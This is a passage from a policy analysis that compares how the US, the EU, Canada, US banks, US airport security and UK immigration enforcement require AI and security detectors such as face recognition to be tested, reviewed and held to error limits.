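The administration argues that slow adoption endangers soldiers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the 2024 memorandum as outdated and says it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. The argument has some merit. A long review of a model that its vendor replaces every few months may end with approval of a discontinued version, and an agency with only one supplier can't switch if that supplier's model fails a test. But neither document gives an example of a useful system that the old rules delayed. The fact sheet also reports that in May 2026 the Department of War reached agreements with eight leading AI companies to put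 their products on its classified networks. The president didn't rescind the old rules until a month later, so they can't have blocked adoption entirely.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, accuses the administration of voicing support for civil liberties while giving agencies little idea how to protect them. The group also objects that parts of the memorandum refer to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

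EPIC wrote this four days after the signing, when the governance policy was still three months away. A detailed policy could supply the instructions that EPIC said were missing, but it would be less likely to restore the bans on particular uses, since the administration removed those deliberately. For a reviewer, the loss of the list of high-impact uses matters most. Without that list, each agency has to decide for itself which detectors need the most testing, and outsiders have nothing to compare its decisions with.

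### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to do most of the work before the product goes on sale. The uses it lists as high-risk include identifying people by their faces at a distance, predicting whether someone will offend, judging the reliability of evidence, and assessing the security risk posed by travellers and migrants. Checking that a person matches their own passport is not on the list.

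Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the product's life. They must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and its instructions must state its accuracy. It must also resist attempts to poison its training data or fool it with altered inputs. The Act covers ordinary performance, degraded inputs and deliberate attack, which is more than M-25-21 specifically requires agencies to test. But it sets no maximum error rate. The provider defines the threshold and has an interest in choosing one that its product will pass.

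Providers then have to show that the system meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For the listed police and border uses, they can do this by checking their own documents and procedures. For remote biometric identification, a provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied European technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor, known as a notified body. If the customer is a police or immigration authority, a public supervisor, often the data protection authority, acts as the notified body.

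The outside assessor can obtain the training and test data and run further tests. It can demand the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has tried all other reasonable ways of checking and found them insufficient. Treating white-box access as a last resort is closer to Cen and Alur's position than to Casper and colleagues'.

The Act also requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. The second review adds limited protection because both reviewers compare the same two faces. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule on the grounds that requiring two reviewers is disproportionate, even though these authorities' mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

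European companies and police won't have to follow most of these requirements until at least 2 December 2027. The requirements for the listed uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, largely because the technical standards were late. Without standards, providers of face recognition could not have assessed their own products, and few outside assessors were ready to do so. Under the Act as passed in 2024, systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

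Since February 2025, a separate EU ban has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places except to look for victims of certain crimes, to prevent a specific and serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious offences listed in the law. Police generally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. A watchlist as long as Croydon's would be hard to fit within these limits. Testing can't determine whether a use is acceptable, and the EU has decided that some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is.

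Many security detectors fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules on credit scoring exempt fraud detection. Components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so most malware and intrusion detectors aren't covered. The Act's list of high-risk uses also omits scanners that look for knives in visitors' bags without identifying anyone, so a stadium could buy one that misses 40% of knives and the Act wouldn't require anyone to test it.

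### Canada's four levels

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to tying the depth of review to the stakes. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire about a system before they use it to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a visa. The score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Expected effects | Outside review | Final decision | Approval |
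|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | The system may decide | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The system may decide | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

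The levels depend on how severe an effect is, how long it lasts and whether anybody can undo it. The experts can come from universities, other governments or specialist companies, and the department has to publish their review or a plain-language summary, whereas an American agency can keep the whole review in-house. The government must also retain the right to access and test proprietary software. Securing this right in the contract avoids a problem that many buyers discover too late.

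The scoring is less convincing. The questionnaire adds up answers on many subjects, so a department could offset one alarming answer with several reassuring ones. If the department scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards, it can also take 15% off its impact score. A system with an impact score of 80% would drop from Level IV to Level III, where it needs one expert instead of two and no approval from ministers. Safeguards do reduce risk, but the department gets the deduction for describing them, before anyone has measured whether they work.

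The directive requires departments to check their data for bias and monitor results, but sets no limit on errors at any level. As first issued, it also excluded national security systems and anything still in a test environment.

### Banks and airports

Banks had to deal with black-box models long before most police forces did. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise American banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. The guidance defines models broadly enough to include many systems that detect fraud and money laundering.

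Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model has to validate it much as it would a model it built itself. It should ask the vendor for test results and for evidence of how the model was developed and what its limitations are. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the bank should rely more on comparison with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the output responds. It should also compare the model's predictions with what later happened, and have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product. The validators should be independent of the people who built the model and those who use it, and they need enough expertise and standing in the bank to force changes. Regulators call this combination "effective challenge".

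An independent reviewer under M-25-21 could work in the office that wants the system, and has no power to enforce their findings. The bank guidance is better on both independence and authority. But it works partly because bank examiners visit regularly and can ask to see the validation, and because a bad model usually costs the bank its own money. It also lets the bank decide what error rate is tolerable. In October 2025 the OCC told smaller banks that they need not validate every model each year and could tailor validation to their own risks.

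Airport security has the strictest approach. By law, the US government must certify explosives detection equipment before it can require airports to deploy it. Tests must show that, under realistic operating conditions, the equipment can detect, alone or as part of a system, the amounts and types of explosive likely to cause catastrophic damage to an airliner. Outside scientists must help develop the test protocols. A government laboratory in New Jersey tests machines with real explosives, and the Transportation Security Administration then tries them in a mock checkpoint and at working airports.

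For explosives scanners, the buyer sets the required detection rate, an independent laboratory measures it, and a vendor that falls short doesn't get the contract. The required rates are classified because an attacker who knew which explosives a scanner often misses would choose those. Secrecy makes more sense here than for street cameras, where the public has a strong interest in knowing how many innocent people the police expect to stop. But it also prevents passengers from judging whether the standard is high enough. Certification covers only the machine as tested in the laboratory, so some installed scanners fell below the standard without anyone noticing.

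In Europe, airport scanners have their own approval system. The AI Act's requirements don't apply to them directly. The European Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for the equipment.

### Face recognition in British immigration enforcement

Britain's Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that removes people who have no right to stay, uses face recognition at ports, with cameras borrowed from the police. Its *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (February 2026) sets a maximum false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 people scanned. The alert threshold is 0.64, as in Croydon.

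Officials measure how often the cameras miss people by putting staff volunteers on a test watchlist, as British Transport Police do. The policy requires them to record the result but sets no minimum. It warns them against trying too hard to catch everyone, since that would produce more false alerts than they could handle. The warning is sensible, but a camera that never raised an alert would satisfy a rule that limited only false alerts. In the first deployment at Holyhead, the cameras scanned 2,038 people over three days and ten sailings and raised no alerts, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026).

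The limit of 1 in 1,000 is also much looser than the test results cited in the same document. Immigration Enforcement cites an earlier National Physical Laboratory test in which the software raised false alerts for 1 person in 6,000, with a watchlist of 10,000 and a lower threshold of 0.60. With a watchlist of 1,000, the rate was 1 in 60,000. Biometric Update reported that the lists at Holyhead had up to 4,868 names, so the expected rate there is about 1 in 12,000 even at that lower threshold. The false alert rate could rise tenfold and still meet the official limit. A limit based on watchlist size would give earlier warning of such a rise.

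The policy also gives no miss rate for the software at 0.64, the threshold Immigration Enforcement uses. It reports that the software recognised 89% of the volunteers at 0.60, and raising the threshold can only lower that share or leave it unchanged. The policy concludes that the software is not biased by race or gender because the differences in the test weren't statistically significant, but a test of limited size can fail to detect a real bias.

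The police force that supplies the cameras is responsible for testing them for bias "when necessary". A senior Home Office official endorses the limit on false alerts, and another official authorises each deployment. The police force and the organisations that employ these officials all want to use the system.

In February, UK watchlists for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement could include only people subject to a deportation order or wanted over immigration crimes. A new version of the policy, dated 8 October, extends the cameras' use to administrative enforcement, which covers people who have broken immigration rules but not necessarily committed a crime. The October rules include accuracy thresholds, according to McConvey's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (2026). *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The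 Dispute Index, 2026) reports that staff still can't act on an alert alone, and quotes Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, who called the change "yet another massive expansion" of facial recognition.

Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, raised an objection that accuracy tests can't address. The Home Office's records have contained errors about people's immigration status, and a watchlist drawn from them could include people who have a right to be in the country. If the software correctly matches such a person, the alert counts as a true one, so the false alert rate could be zero even if officers stopped the wrong people every day. To find these errors, a reviewer would have to check a random sample of watchlist entries against the original case files. If all 300 entries in a sample were correct, the share of wrong entries in the whole watchlist would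 probably be below 1%.

The Home Office plans broader rules. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced on 4 November that an independent watchdog will oversee police use of the technology, and that forces will have to use systems that have been rigorously and independently tested for bias. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. A legal code of practice will set standards for all forces. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), also from the Home Office, extends the planned framework to other public bodies, which could include Immigration Enforcement. The announcement sets no error limits. The watchdog's advice on standards will be the natural place for them, and it could start by adding a minimum detection rate to the immigration rules.

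### The rules side by side

| Rules | What triggers a review | Tests | Who reviews | Numerical limit on errors | Security uses that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (US agencies) | High-impact use | Tests before deployment, by query if necessary, then monitoring | Agency employee outside the development team | None | Intelligence agencies, national security systems, pilots, waived uses |
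| NSPM-11 (US national security) | Adoption of any AI system | "Rigorous" testing, with methods to follow | Left to later policy | None in the memorandum | None by name |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Use on the high-risk list | Accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack | Provider, or an outside body for some biometrics | Provider sets its own | Military and national security, fraud detection, most cybersecurity |
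| Canada's directive | Support for an administrative decision | Bias checks on data, then monitoring | Nobody to two outside experts, by level | None | National security systems, in the original version |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Use of a model by a bank | Sensitivity analysis, comparison with other models and with outcomes | Validators independent of developers and users | Bank sets its own | Everything outside banking |
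| US airport certification | Required deployment of explosives detectors | Laboratory tests with explosives, then trials | Government laboratory | Yes, but classified | Scanners at schools, stadiums and stations |
| UK immigration policy of February 2026 | Each live deployment | Volunteers on a test watchlist, count of false alerts | Immigration officials and the supplying police force | 1 false alert in 1,000 people, no limit on misses | Searches of stored photographs |

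Levy and Perl propose that the authorities publish a maximum failure probability before testing begins. Only the standards in the last two rows come close to this. The American airport standard covers misses but is secret, and the British one is public but covers only false alerts. None of the public rules sets a confidence level, so a British official could report a false-alert rate of zero after scanning only 500 people.

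One reason to leave out numeric limits is that M-25-21 covers everything from medical devices to translation, and no single error rate would suit them all. A fixed number can also become outdated, or turn into a target that vendors meet but don't improve on. But a general rule could require each agency to choose a limit before testing, give its reasons and report the upper confidence bound next to it. That would add perhaps a page to the impact assessment the agency already has to write.

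None of the rules in the table applies to the mail company, because it isn't a public body or a bank and its detector looks for malware rather than people. The company may have general duties to protect personal data, but none of these rules requires it to test the detector before relying on it. This gap is easier to defend than the one for stadium scanners, because the mail company suffers most of the harm from its own mistakes, while stadium visitors have to rely on scanners that may never have been tested.
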